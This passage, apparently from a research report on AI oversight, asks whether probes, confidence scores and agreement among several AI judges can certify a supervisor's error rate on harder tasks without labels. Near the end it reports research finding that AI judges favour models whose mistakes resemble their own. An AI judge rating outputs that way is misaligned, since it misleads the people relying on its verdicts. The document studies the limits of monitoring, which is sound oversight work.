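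Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, ran a similar test with probes that read only the question. Each model attempted every question 100 times, and the probe predicted the share of correct attempts. They measured the probes' accuracy with the Brier score, here the average squared gap between the predicted and actual shares. Zero is perfect, and predicting 50% for every question can never score worse than 0.25. The table shows scores on 90 AIME questions from 2024 to 2026 for probes trained on four different datasets. The last dataset, TriviaQA, consists of general-knowledge questions.

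| Model | Accuracy on AIME | AIME probe | MATH probe | GSM8K probe | TriviaQA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 47% | 0.109 | 0.120 | 0.162 | 0.132 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 0.058 | 0.077 | 0.157 | 0.108 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 69% | 0.097 | 0.253 | 0.125 | 0.151 |

The results for Olmo and Qwen match the view's prediction. On AIME, the MATH probe does almost as well as the AIME probe and better than the one trained on easy GSM8K problems, so a developer would do well to train on the hardest labelled tasks available. That advice would have backfired for gpt-oss-20b, whose MATH probe did worse on AIME than a constant guess of 50% and worse than the probe trained on GSM8K. The gap between 0.097 and 0.253 is too large to be explained by the small sample of ninety questions. A developer could not have predicted this failure from the MATH results, where the MATH probe for gpt-oss-20b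 was the most accurate of the three.

For two of the three models, the TriviaQA probe also did better on AIME than the GSM8K probe did. A likely reason is that the models got 93% to 96% of the GSM8K problems right but only 49% to 65% of the trivia questions, so the GSM8K probe was trained on few failures and learned to predict them rarely.

For factual questions, transfer within the subject is more dependable. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used an even simpler probe, which also reads only the question. They averaged the activations for questions the model answered correctly and for those it got wrong, and used the difference between the two averages as the correctness direction. They trained the probe on TriviaQA for six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested it on questions about which country a city is in, when a notable person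 was born and which country won an Olympic event. On all three datasets, it ranked questions better than the models' stated confidence did. It also beat classifiers that saw only the text of the question, by 5 to 18 AUROC points on cities and 10 to 22 on birth years. This lead shrank to between 4 and 15 points on the Olympic questions, which were harder.

The comparison with text-only classifiers matters because a probe may detect features of the question instead of anything about the model. Questions about obscure people are hard for most models, and a classifier can learn that from the wording. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) applied this check to three models of about 2 to 3 billion parameters. On Kazei's own set of 784 factual questions, the activations of Qwen3-1.7B predicted correctness at most 3 percentage points better than features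 of the question did, a difference within the noise. Llama 3.2 3B had a much stronger signal. Its probe beat the question features by 21 to 25 points on two standard factual datasets, and it kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome when tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. That advantage collapsed for Qwen and Gemma 2 2B.

Kazei points out that Llama's developers trained it to refuse questions it tended to answer confidently and wrongly, and that the published reports on Qwen and Gemma describe nothing similar. If that training explains the difference, developers can create a portable signal. But the comparison covers only three models, and they also differ in many other ways.

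The results for code are less encouraging. In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) trained probes to predict whether a program would pass its tests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained algorithm problems, the best probes that read a single token had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for four open models. On BigCodeBench-Instruct, whose tasks rely on software libraries and leave more unstated, the AUROC was only about 0.65 to 0.73, even though Klassert had trained the probes on that benchmark. By Brier score, their probabilities there were at most about 11% better than always predicting the model's average success rate. Klassert found that probes can transfer between code tasks but still lose accuracy on work resembling real software projects. Even probes trained on labels from BigCodeBench-Instruct were weak on its tasks, and a transferred probe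 is unlikely to do much better.

### Transfer across subjects

The correctness direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found on trivia questions also worked on simple sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", where it beat the best alternative by 28 to 39 AUROC points. But on GSM8K word problems, it was close to guessing for every model, however many trivia questions they trained it on. The obstacle therefore seems to be reasoning over several steps rather than arithmetic. A probe at the end of the question reads the model's state before the model has taken any of the steps that help decide whether its answer is correct. The logic probe of Zhang and colleagues, which reads the activations after each attempt, did carry over to word problems, with an AUROC of 0.77.

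In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) asked why probes so often fail to transfer. They trained probes for Qwen 2.5 7B on seven datasets and compared the probes' directions. Probes transferred among three sets of general factual questions, but not well between those sets and biology or mathematics. The cosine similarity between two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular, was below 0.5 for most pairs but above 0.7 for the two most similar factual datasets. Performance dropped substantially when they trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh. Even the best combination of the six directions, found using labels from the seventh dataset, did not match a probe trained directly on that dataset.

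This is strong evidence against a single direction that works on every task, but "orthogonal" overstates how different the directions are. With 3,584 activations, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so a similarity of 0.3 or 0.4 would suggest that two tasks share a good deal. Similarity between directions also explained only about 35% of the variation in how well probes transferred. Each task might have a signal partly shared with other tasks, mixed with cues that help only on that task.

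Srey and colleagues tested a different kind of shift, a change in question format, and reached a similar conclusion. They used seven datasets of short-answer, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. For Qwen3-8B, a probe on the activations at the last token of the answer had an average AUROC of 0.79 on a new dataset in the same format and 0.60 on one in a different format. A feature they call internal variance fell only from 0.76 to 0.75. It combines two measures of how much the activations vary between layers with the model's uncertainty about each next token. The ranking of the features changed considerably with Gemma-3-12B, though, so a developer could not assume that the best feature for one model would be the best for another. More complex probes generally transferred worse than simple ones.

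Some single-number features failed in a more troubling way. A probe trained on one number learns little more than whether high values indicate right or wrong answers. Srey and colleagues found that this relationship could differ between training datasets, so two probes sometimes ranked the same test answers in nearly opposite orders. A developer who filtered verdicts with the wrong probe would keep the least reliable ones.

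Calibration worsens more than ranking when the subject changes. In the most extreme case, Yang and colleagues took a probe trained on GSM8K for gpt-oss-20b and applied it to SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. The model answered 3.9% of them correctly. The probe's Brier score was 0.86, meaning its predictions were typically off by about 93 percentage points, so it must have predicted success on nearly every question. The probe trained on TriviaQA scored 0.09 on the same questions.

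*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) tested a method that improved calibration on new datasets within a subject, but not consistently across subjects. Kale trained a probe on activations recorded after the model had answered, then trained a second predictor to reproduce the probe's probabilities from activations recorded before the answer. With 500 training examples, the method lowered the average calibration error on a new dataset in the same subject for each of five open models, for example from 0.31 to 0.27 for Qwen3-14B. Across subjects, the errors ranged from 0.55 to 0.63 with or without the method.

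Those numbers are also poor in absolute terms. Kale balanced the datasets so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of the examples, so stating 50% every time would give a calibration error of at most 0.15. The method improves on an ordinary probe within a subject, but that constant guess would be better calibrated than either.

More varied training data helps in some cases, but not reliably. Yang and colleagues trained a probe for Olmo on TriviaQA and GSM8K together, and it scored 0.113 on AIME, nearly as good as the AIME probe's 0.109. But in the leave-one-out test by Azizian and colleagues, performance dropped on all seven datasets, even though the training mixture included a similar dataset for most of them. The mixture for GSM8K, for example, contained SVAMP, a set of simpler arithmetic problems.

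### Why ranking survives better than calibration

Part of the explanation is that the model is right less often in harder domains. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time in the labelled domain, and a certain pattern of activations is twice as common when it is right as when it is wrong. The odds of a right answer are 9 to 1 overall and 18 to 1 when the pattern appears, so a calibrated probe gives answers with the pattern a 95% probability of being right. Now suppose the model is right only 40% of the time in a harder domain, and the pattern is still twice as common when it is right. The odds are then 2 to 3 overall and 4 to 3 with the pattern, which is a probability of 57%. The probe still assigns 95% to answers with the pattern, although it ranks answers as well as before.

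This is the label shift described earlier, and it would occur even if models had a perfectly general signal of correctness. Calling the target domain harder means that the model is less accurate there. So the hypothesis of a general signal, by itself, supports the transfer of rankings but not of probabilities. To correct the probabilities, the developer would need to know how often the model is right in the target domain.

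If a developer has a fixed budget for human review, an accurate ranking is useful without any correction to the scores. For example, if people can review half of an AI judge's verdicts, the developer sends them the half with the lowest scores, whatever the absolute values are. Suppose the judge is right half the time and the probe has an AUROC of 0.76, as the MATH probe did on AIME. If the scores of right and wrong verdicts follow bell curves of equal width, the error rate in the unreviewed half is about 31% instead of 50%.

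That is a real improvement, but it is still far from the limits developers usually want. To bring the error rate down to 10% with the same probe, the developer would have to reject about 95% of the verdicts, and would again need labels from the target domain to find the right threshold.

### A confidence score that needs no training

Probes may transfer badly because they learn patterns specific to their training data. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi avoid that risk by using a score that requires no training, the averaged probability described earlier. They call it "simulated annotators" because the prompts stand in for several people with different preferences, each prompt containing different worked examples. The developer uses labels only to set the threshold.

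They use this score in a cascade of judges. The cheapest judge evaluates each comparison first, and its verdict stands if its confidence passes a threshold set for it on the calibration set. Otherwise, the comparison goes to a stronger, more expensive judge with its own threshold, and so on up to the strongest. If the strongest judge is not confident enough, the system gives no verdict. A weak judge can therefore decide easy comparisons without weakening the guarantee, as long as its confidence indicates reasonably well which comparisons are easy for it.

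Jung and colleagues also tested their procedure on comparisons of texts from models that were absent from the calibration set. Agreement with people still met the target level in over 90% of the runs, the success rate that is guaranteed when there is no shift. This is the best result in this line of work for this report's question, because it concerns AI judges and tests the guarantee itself, whereas most probe studies report only AUROC or calibration error.

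The shift to new models is mild, however. A new model may have a different style, but the judges still make the same kind of comparison by the same standard, and people can still tell which text is better. There is no particular reason for the judges to be less accurate at a given level of confidence. Harder tasks do provide a reason, because averaging over prompts exposes only verdicts that depend on the choice of examples, as a judge's verdicts often do when it is unsure. A judge that lacks the knowledge to spot a flaw in a difficult proof may miss it under every prompt and give the wrong verdict with high confidence each time. The test with new models contains few such cases, if any, so its success is weak evidence about how the judges would do on them.

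### From a record of successful transfers to a guarantee

A defender of this view could reply that a developer doesn't need a theorem if the method has worked often enough, but it has been tried on very few domains. Suppose the developer fits an estimate on some labelled domains, tests it on others, and treats each new domain as one trial. The binomial bound then applies to domains as it does to verdicts. If an estimate transferred successfully to all seven of seven new domains, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would still be 35%. No probe in these experiments has a record that good, and lowering the bound to 10% would take 29 domains without a failure.

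Even perfect results on 29 domains would be evidence about the target domain only if it resembled a random draw from the same pool. A domain without known answers does not, because every tested domain had answers that somebody could check. The developer is also likely to care most about the hardest tasks, where the mathematics probes were worst calibrated.

The evidence supports the more modest claim that, within a subject, a probe or confidence score that works on easy tasks will often still rank harder ones better than chance. That ranking is useful to a developer with limited time for human review. The evidence doesn't support carrying over a threshold and its error limit to harder tasks. That would require accuracy at a given score to stay the same, and it often did not on AIME and SimpleQA, where researchers had the answers to check against.

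## The view that no guarantee is possible without labels from the harder domain

A third view, from learning theory, is that only checking the answers could have revealed how badly calibrated the probes were on AIME and SimpleQA. Unlabelled cases from the harder domain are compatible with very different error rates, so any method that derives a guarantee from them depends on an assumption that such data cannot confirm.

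### Two targets that look identical

The basic argument uses two imaginary target domains. In both, every case has the same input and the same score. The supervisor's verdict is right with probability 1/4 in the first domain and 3/4 in the second. A developer has data from the labelled domain and unlimited unlabelled target cases, and wants to estimate the chance that the verdict is right in the target domain.

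1. The labelled cases are the same whichever target is the real one, and so are the unlabelled target cases. Any procedure therefore returns the same estimate q for both targets.
2. The estimate is off by |q − 1/4| for the first target and by |q − 3/4| for the second.
3. These distances add up to at least 1/2, because 1/4 and 3/4 are that far apart. At least one of them is therefore 1/4 or more.

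Choosing q at random doesn't help, because the third step holds for every q and therefore on average. Afrin and Shihab (2026) give this proof for calibration in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, an audit of AI judges. If the verdict could always be wrong in one target and always right in the other, the unavoidable error would rise to 1/2, and the developer could do no better than answer 50% every time.

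An upper limit on the error rate has the same problem. To be true of both targets, it must be at least 75%, even if the real target is the one with 25% errors. A developer can therefore always state a true limit, but it may be too high to be useful. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) contains a similar result for prediction sets, that without restrictions on how answers depend on inputs in the target, no label-free method can make the sets both valid for every class of answer and efficiently small. *After the Federation* (2026) contains a similar result for choosing between models, that a developer who replaces a model based on unlabelled data can't guarantee both that the replacement is never worse and that it is sometimes better.

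None of this contradicts the reweighting argument. Under overlap and covariate shift, the labelled cases show whether the chance of a right verdict is 1/4 or 3/4, so the two targets can look identical only if one of those assumptions fails. For a frozen AI judge that reads the full text, overlap is the assumption that fails. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves a version of the result for this case, in which the two targets have opposite answers only on inputs that never occur in the labelled domain.

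The uncertainty is then confined to the kinds of input that the labelled domain lacks. Suppose 40% of target cases are of kinds that the labelled domain contains, with a reweighted error rate of 5%, and the other 60% are of new kinds. The overall error rate could be anywhere from 2%, if the supervisor gets all the new kinds right, to 62%, if it gets them all wrong, however much unlabelled data is available.

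### A bound on the error in a new domain

The best-known general result on this problem is a bound from *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues, 2010). It applies to a correctness predictor, h, that gives a yes-or-no answer, such as "the verdict is right if the score is above 0.62". The developer picks h from a class of predictors, such as all possible thresholds or all linear probes. The predictor makes an error when it calls a wrong verdict right or a right one wrong. The derivation has five steps.

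1. Let h* be the predictor in the class whose errors in the two domains have the smallest sum, and call that sum λ, the joint error. Nobody has to find h*.
2. Whenever h is wrong on a target case, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So h's target error is at most h*'s target error plus the rate at which they disagree in the target.
3. Define the discrepancy d as twice the largest difference between the domains in how often any two predictors in the class disagree. The disagreement rate in the target is then at most the rate in the labelled domain plus d/2.
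4. In the labelled domain, h and h* can disagree only where one of them is wrong. So they disagree there at most as often as h's error plus h*'s error.
5. The two errors of h* add up to λ, which gives

target error of h ≤ labelled error of h + d/2 + λ.

The developer can measure the first term on labelled cases. The second requires only unlabelled cases, provided the class of predictors is not too rich. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* that the developer can calculate it by training a classifier to tell the domains apart. The classifier must work by marking the cases on which some pair of predictors in the class disagrees. Half the discrepancy, d/2, is then 1 minus the sum of the best such classifier's error rates in the two domains. If it misclassifies 5% of the cases in each, d/2 is 0.9. The third term, λ, depends on the right answers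 in the target domain, so the developer can't measure it without labels.

The two imaginary targets differ only in this last term, λ. Suppose the labelled domain also consists of that one input, with verdicts right 3/4 of the time, and h always predicts "right". For both targets, the developer measures a labelled error of 25% and a discrepancy of zero. In the target where verdicts are right 3/4 of the time, λ is 25% + 25% = 50%, so the bound is 75%, while h's true error is 25%. In the target where verdicts are right 1/4 of the time, λ is 100%, because predicting "right" and predicting "wrong" each give errors that sum to 100% across the two domains. The bound is therefore 125%, while h's true error is 75%.

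If a developer has other reason to believe that λ is small, the bound also limits the selective risk. Each wrong verdict that h accepts counts as one of its errors, so the selective risk is at most h's target error divided by the acceptance rate. With a labelled error of 8%, a d/2 of 5% and an assumed λ of 7%, the target error is at most 20%. If h accepts 80% of the target cases, at most a quarter of the accepted verdicts are wrong.

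With probes, the bound usually fails earlier, at the second term. Suppose a linear classifier can use the model's activations to separate labelled tasks from target tasks perfectly. That classifier has the same form as a linear probe, so it belongs to the same class. If we compare it with a probe that always predicts "right", the two disagree on every case in one domain and on none in the other. The second term, half the discrepancy, is therefore 1, and the bound is at least 100% however good the probe is. The theorem then gives no information about the probe's error on the target tasks, where the probe may still be accurate.

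A developer can reduce the discrepancy by using a predictor that uses only a single score. Two thresholds give different predictions only for scores between them, so d/2 is the largest difference between the domains in the share of cases within any one range of scores. This difference is often small, but a predictor with less information is less likely to work in both domains, so λ may grow. Zhao describes the same trade-off for networks trained to remove information about which domain an input came from.

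### The impossibility theorems and their assumptions

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) show in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no algorithm can avoid the unmeasurable term, so it is not just a weakness of this particular proof. They consider three assumptions: covariate shift, a small discrepancy and a small joint error. The algorithm receives a labelled sample from the source domain and an unlabelled sample from the target domain, both arbitrarily large, and must produce a predictor for the target.

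In both theorems, covariate shift holds, yet for every algorithm some way of assigning answers makes its predictor wrong on at least half of the target, with probability at least 1/2. In the first theorem, λ is as small as one likes but the discrepancy may be large. The class of predictors must contain at least three that are nested on some set of inputs, as thresholds are. In the second, the discrepancy is as small as one likes but λ may be large. The class must be simple compared with the number of possible inputs, for example one with a finite VC dimension (a measure of how many inputs a class can label in every possible way) on an infinite set of inputs.

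In the theorems, an adversary chooses the answers after seeing the algorithm, so they prove that every algorithm has some bad case but not that bad cases are common.

Redko and colleagues give an example in which the domains are close but λ is large. In a supervision version of it, tasks are ranked by difficulty, with odd-numbered tasks forming the labelled domain and even-numbered tasks the target. The supervisor gets every labelled task right and every target task wrong. Every range of difficulty contains nearly equal shares of both domains, so the discrepancy for thresholds is tiny. The covariate shift assumption also holds, but only because no task occurs in both domains, so none can violate it.

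Overlap would exclude that example, but it isn't enough for samples of realistic size. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, study a case that should be easy. Every input is at least half as common in the labelled domain as in the target, and the verdicts in the target are either all right or all wrong, so one labelled target case would settle the question. Without that label, the two samples together must contain at least √((1 − 2(ε + δ))N) cases, where N is the number of possible inputs, ε the permitted error and δ the permitted chance of failure. With both set to 10% and a trillion possible inputs, that is about 775,000 cases. So many are needed because the labelled domain may also contain a second group of inputs with the opposite result. The developer can tell which group the target belongs to only if the same input turns up in both samples, which is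 rare.

Assuming that similar inputs have the same answer helps only when each input is described by only a few numbers. If the inputs lie in a cube with sides of length 1, and inputs with different answers must be nearly 1 apart, then with the same ε and δ the minimum number of cases is about 800 in 20 dimensions. It is more than 10⁵⁷ in 384 dimensions, the number Lin and colleagues used to describe prompts. Real texts are surely more regular than this worst case, but anyone proving a guarantee has to state what the regularity is. Ben-David and Urner also show that unlabelled data can help, because in some settings where large samples are unavoidable, nearly all of the cases can be unlabelled ones from the target domain.

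Ben David and colleagues prove that reweighting can do harm if covariate shift fails. Suppose labelled tasks are spread evenly over a difficulty scale from 0 to 1, and target tasks lie between 0.9 and 1. On labelled tasks, the supervisor is right below 0.7, wrong from 0.7 to 0.9 and right again above 0.9. The developer's predictors all have the form "right below difficulty t". Without weights, the best choice is t = 0.7, which rejects the supervisor's verdict on every target task. With weights, only the labelled tasks above 0.9 count, so the best choice is t = 1, which accepts every verdict. The developer has the same data whether or not covariate shift holds. If it holds, reweighting turns a predictor that is always wrong on target tasks into one that is always right. If the supervisor instead gets every target task wrong, reweighting makes the developer accept wrong verdicts that the unweighted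 predictor would have rejected.

### When unlabelled data can identify accuracy

The theorems so far concern learning a predictor, but a developer who already has a supervisor may only want to know how often it is right. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that estimating this accuracy is in general no easier than learning a predictor. The proof assumes perfect knowledge of the labelled domain and of the target's inputs, so sample size is not an issue, and it allows any classifier. Under those conditions, the target accuracy is identifiable if and only if the available information determines the probability of each answer for every target input.

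Anyone who knows those chances can calculate the accuracy. To see why the accuracy cannot be determined without them, suppose two different sets of chances both fit the information. Consider a classifier that answers "yes" wherever the first set makes "yes" more likely than the second does, and "no" everywhere else. It is more accurate under the first set than under the second, so the information does not determine its accuracy. A method that worked for every possible supervisor would therefore have to determine the answers themselves. The theorem does not rule out a method that works for one particular supervisor, but the developer would need to know something special about that supervisor.

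Covariate shift with overlap and label shift each determine the chances, but they give different values, so no method can be right under both. For the fact-checking system, if the acceptance rate fell from 85% to 75% under label shift, about 40% of verdicts would be wrong and the selective risk would be 28%, as calculated earlier. Under covariate shift with the accept-or-reject decision as the input, accuracy among accepted and among rejected verdicts would stay the same, so about 16% of all verdicts would be wrong and the selective risk would still be 8%. The acceptance rate alone isn't enough to tell which assumption holds.

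*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) reports a related limit for choosing which weak supervisors should train a student model. Even unlimited unlabelled data show only how the supervisors' predictions relate to each other, not how they relate to the truth.

Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, are more optimistic about labelled source data but find a similar limit. They assume that at least one feature on a known list connects the domains, meaning that target cases lie close to labelled ones in that feature and cases close in it have the same answer. This assumption makes precise the hope that models carry a general signal of correctness. The developer's needs then depend on whether the data can eliminate the misleading features.

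Suppose the list contains two features of a verdict, the agreement share and the AI's stated confidence, and only one of them works in the target. If the other already fails in the labelled domain, labelled data are enough to eliminate it. If both work there, but one takes values in the target that never occurred among labelled cases, unlabelled target data are enough to eliminate that one. But if both work perfectly in the labelled domain and conflict in the target, where half the verdicts have high agreement and low confidence and the other half the reverse, the two features look equally good. No amount of unlabelled data is then enough to determine which to trust, though a few labelled target cases would be.

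Bhattacharjee and colleagues also criticise bounds based on discrepancy as often too pessimistic. In their example where labelled data are enough, the labelled domain has no cases in large parts of the target, so both reweighting and the Ben-David bound would fail. Unlabelled target data can also be unhelpful because the labelled data are already enough. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that if the developer's family of models contains the true rule and covariate shift holds, an ordinary fit to the labelled data is the best possible in the worst case, up to a constant factor. But checking whether the family contains the rule for harder tasks requires target labels.

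### How well estimates without labels do in practice

A practical reply is that adversaries don't choose real tasks, so the worst cases may be rare. Despite their own theorem, Garg and colleagues developed a method called average thresholded confidence that often estimates accuracy well. The developer sets a threshold so that the share of labelled cases scoring below it equals the error rate on those cases. The predicted error rate in the target is the share of target cases scoring below the threshold. If a supervisor is wrong on 12% of labelled cases, the threshold is the score with 12% of those cases below it. If 30% of target cases fall below the threshold, the method predicts a 30% error rate.

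The estimates for an ImageNet classifier were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on new versions of ImageNet, a large photo collection. Estimates made by reweighting labelled cases by the classifier's confidence were off by 6.5 points. The researchers also trained classifiers on broad categories of objects, then tested them on altered or newly collected photos of kinds seen in training and on photos of kinds absent from training. The table gives the average error in percentage points for four of these tests.

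| Test | Thresholded confidence, familiar kinds | Thresholded confidence, new kinds | Reweighting, familiar kinds | Reweighting, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 4.2 | 6.6 | 11.1 | 22.0 |
| Entity-30 | 7.6 | 10.6 | 14.5 | 26.9 |
| Living-17 | 4.2 | 11.4 | 11.1 | 27.0 |
| Nonliving-26 | 10.3 | 18.3 | 17.2 | 31.5 |

This is good evidence that real shifts are milder than the worst cases the theorems allow, at least for image classifiers of that period. But harder tasks are more like new kinds of object than new photos of familiar ones, and an estimate that is off by 7 to 18 points can't support a 10% error limit. The figures are also averages over many shifts, so some individual estimates were worse.

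Garg and colleagues identify one cause of bias in a simple model where a boundary separates cases with two different answers. Their method estimates a classifier's accuracy correctly if the only problem is that the classifier relies on a misleading feature that becomes less common, but it overestimates accuracy if target cases lie closer to the boundary than the labelled ones did. Being closer to the boundary is one natural meaning of "harder", so the method would overstate a supervisor's reliability on tasks that are harder in this sense. It also cannot detect when a supervisor is confidently wrong, because the scores then look the same as before.

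### A bound from the worst plausible disagreement

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, try to turn the empirical optimism into a bound. A predictor's error rate is the rate at which it disagrees with the truth. Its target error therefore equals its labelled error plus the increase in that disagreement from one domain to the other. The truth in the target is unknown, so the developer trains a stand-in, called a critic, to agree with the predictor on labelled cases and disagree with it as much as possible on target cases. If the critic's disagreement increases at least as much as the truth's does, then

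target error ≤ labelled error + the critic's increase in disagreement,

plus a small allowance for sampling. Suppose a correctness predictor is wrong on 8% of labelled cases, and the best critic disagrees with it on 3% of labelled cases and 25% of target cases. The increase is 22 points, so the bound is 30%. Unlike the Ben-David bound, this one contains no term that the developer can't calculate.

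The developer can calculate the critic's disagreement, but needs labels from the target to check the condition, which compares that number with the truth's disagreement there. Rosenfeld and Garg defend the condition by appealing to simplicity. If every reasonably simple rule that fits the labelled data implies a low target error, they argue, the error is more likely to be low than the truth is to be very complicated. They also say that no bound on error under distribution shift is possible without assumptions.

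This defence is weaker for a correctness predictor than for an image classifier. It assumes that some simple function of the model's internal representation is highly accurate in the target, yet even a probe trained on AIME answers had an AUROC of only 0.80 on AIME. Allowing more complicated critics makes this assumption more plausible, but they can disagree with the predictor on more of the target, which pushes the bound towards 100%. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) also shows that minimising the loss used to train the critic doesn't necessarily maximise disagreement, even with unlimited data. If the critic disagrees less than it could, the bound is too low.

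### Refusing unfamiliar cases

A developer can refuse to accept verdicts on unfamiliar cases instead of estimating the errors in them. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, prove that this restores a guarantee for any target inputs, including ones chosen by an adversary.

1. The developer fits a predictor to the labelled cases.
2. The developer searches the same class for a rival that agrees with the predictor on nearly all labelled cases but disagrees with it on many target cases.
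3. The developer rejects every case on which the two disagree, then searches again among the remaining cases, until there is no such rival left.

The true rule also agrees with the predictor on labelled cases, provided the predictor fits them well. If the true rule disagreed with the predictor on many of the accepted target cases, it would be a rival, and the search would not have ended. So the predictor's error on the accepted target cases must be low. The proof requires the true rule to be the same in both domains and to belong to a class of finite VC dimension. Goldwasser and colleagues also have guarantees for when no predictor in the class fits perfectly, which is the realistic case for probes.

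In the earlier example, 60% of target cases were of new kinds, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 2% to 62%. Rejecting all of those cases would guarantee an error rate of 5% on the remaining 40%, but the guarantee would cover only tasks that resemble ones with known answers.

The method limits how many cases the developer rejects in the labelled domain, but not in the target. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes that the guarantees depend on the total variation distance between the domains. The rejection rate in the target can exceed the rate in the labelled domain by up to that distance, which is 0.6 in the running example of easy and hard cases. A method that rejects 2% of labelled cases could therefore reject up to 62% of target cases. If the domains don't overlap at all, it could reject every target case.

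A method that refuses unfamiliar cases also gives no protection when the supervisor becomes less accurate on familiar ones. Suppose the single input shared by the two imaginary targets also occurs in the labelled domain, where verdicts on it are usually right. The method then accepts that input in both targets, even though three in four verdicts are wrong in one of them.

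## The view that several supervisors can replace the missing labels

In the argument with two imaginary targets, the developer sees only one verdict per case. If several supervisors judge the same cases without consulting each other, the developer also learns how often they agree, which depends on how accurate they are. Two supervisors who are nearly always right will nearly always agree, while two who guess between two answers will agree only half the time. Some researchers therefore hope to use agreement to measure accuracy on the hard tasks without knowing the answers.

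The idea began in medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated how often observers made errors in patients' records when nobody knew the true entries. Their method starts with a rough guess at the true entries, such as the majority view. It then estimates each observer's error rates as if that guess were correct, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

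### How agreement reveals accuracy

With three judges and yes-or-no verdicts, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. It assumes that yes and no are the right answer equally often, that each judge is as accurate when the answer is yes as when it is no, that the judges err independently, and that each is right more than half the time. *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran, 2014) gives a version for online workers.

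1. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, their agreement rate is g₁₂ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).
2. Let s = 2a − 1 be a judge's advantage over guessing, which is 0 for a guesser and 1 for a perfect judge. The equation then simplifies to 2g₁₂ − 1 = s₁s₂.
3. Three judges form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknowns. Multiplying the two equations that involve the first judge and dividing by the other gives s₁² = (2g₁₂ − 1)(2g₁₃ − 1)/(2g₂₃ − 1).
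4. The first judge is better than chance, so s₁ is the positive square root, and a₁ = (1 + s₁)/2.

If every pair agrees on 68% of cases, then 2g − 1 is 0.36 for each pair, s is 0.6, and each judge is right 80% of the time.

The developer has to assume that judges beat chance because judges who are right only 20% of the time would also agree on 68% of cases. Accuracies of 1/4 and 3/4, as in the two imaginary targets, likewise both produce 62.5% agreement. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which concerns AI judges, uses a version of Dawid and Skene's method that chooses between the high and low accuracies by following the majority vote. That is reasonable on easy tasks, but on hard ones most judges may choose a tempting wrong answer.

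The accuracies also give a reliability estimate for each case. Three independent judges who are each right 80% of the time are unanimous on 52% of cases, and 98.5% of their unanimous verdicts are right. When they split two to one, the majority is right 80% of the time. A developer who accepted only unanimous verdicts would expect a selective risk of 1.5%.

Joglekar and colleagues also derived confidence intervals for the error rates and checked them on three sets of human judgements. On two of the sets, the intervals contained the workers' measured error rates at least as often as they should have. On the third, they fell slightly short, but only at low confidence levels. The method worked reasonably well even though the workers' errors were not independent, since they made more errors on hard tasks. But the test was not demanding. One set had only 48 tasks, so an agreement rate of 68% would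 be uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way, enough to hide a moderate bias. In another, the researchers took the majority answer as the truth, so any mistake shared by most workers was counted as correct.

### The same votes from worse judges

Now suppose the judges share a misconception. On two thirds of cases, each is right 80% of the time, as before. On the other third, something misleading makes each judge wrong 80% of the time. Overall, each judge is right only 60% of the time. But judges who are wrong 80% of the time agree with each other as often as judges who are right 80% of the time, so every pair still agrees on 68% of cases, and the calculation still puts each judge's accuracy at 80%. Only 66% of the unanimous verdicts are right, instead of the expected 98.5%.

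If yes and no are equally common in both groups of cases, every combination of votes occurs exactly as often as it would with independent judges who are right 80% of the time. This holds for any number of judges, so neither adding more nor using better statistics can reveal the problem. The impossibility argument applies again, with the votes in place of the inputs. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) drops the independence assumption and models which judges tend to vote together. This can keep near-copies of one model from being counted as independent judges, but the votes in this example show no unusual dependence to model.

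The correlation between two judges' errors in the example is 1/3, where 0 means they err independently and 1 means they err on exactly the same cases. The correlation between language models' errors is often higher than 1/3.

### Shared errors among language models

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the mistakes of 130 models overlapped beyond what chance would produce given their accuracies. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend.

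Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). So a judge can share errors with the system it supervises as well as with other judges.

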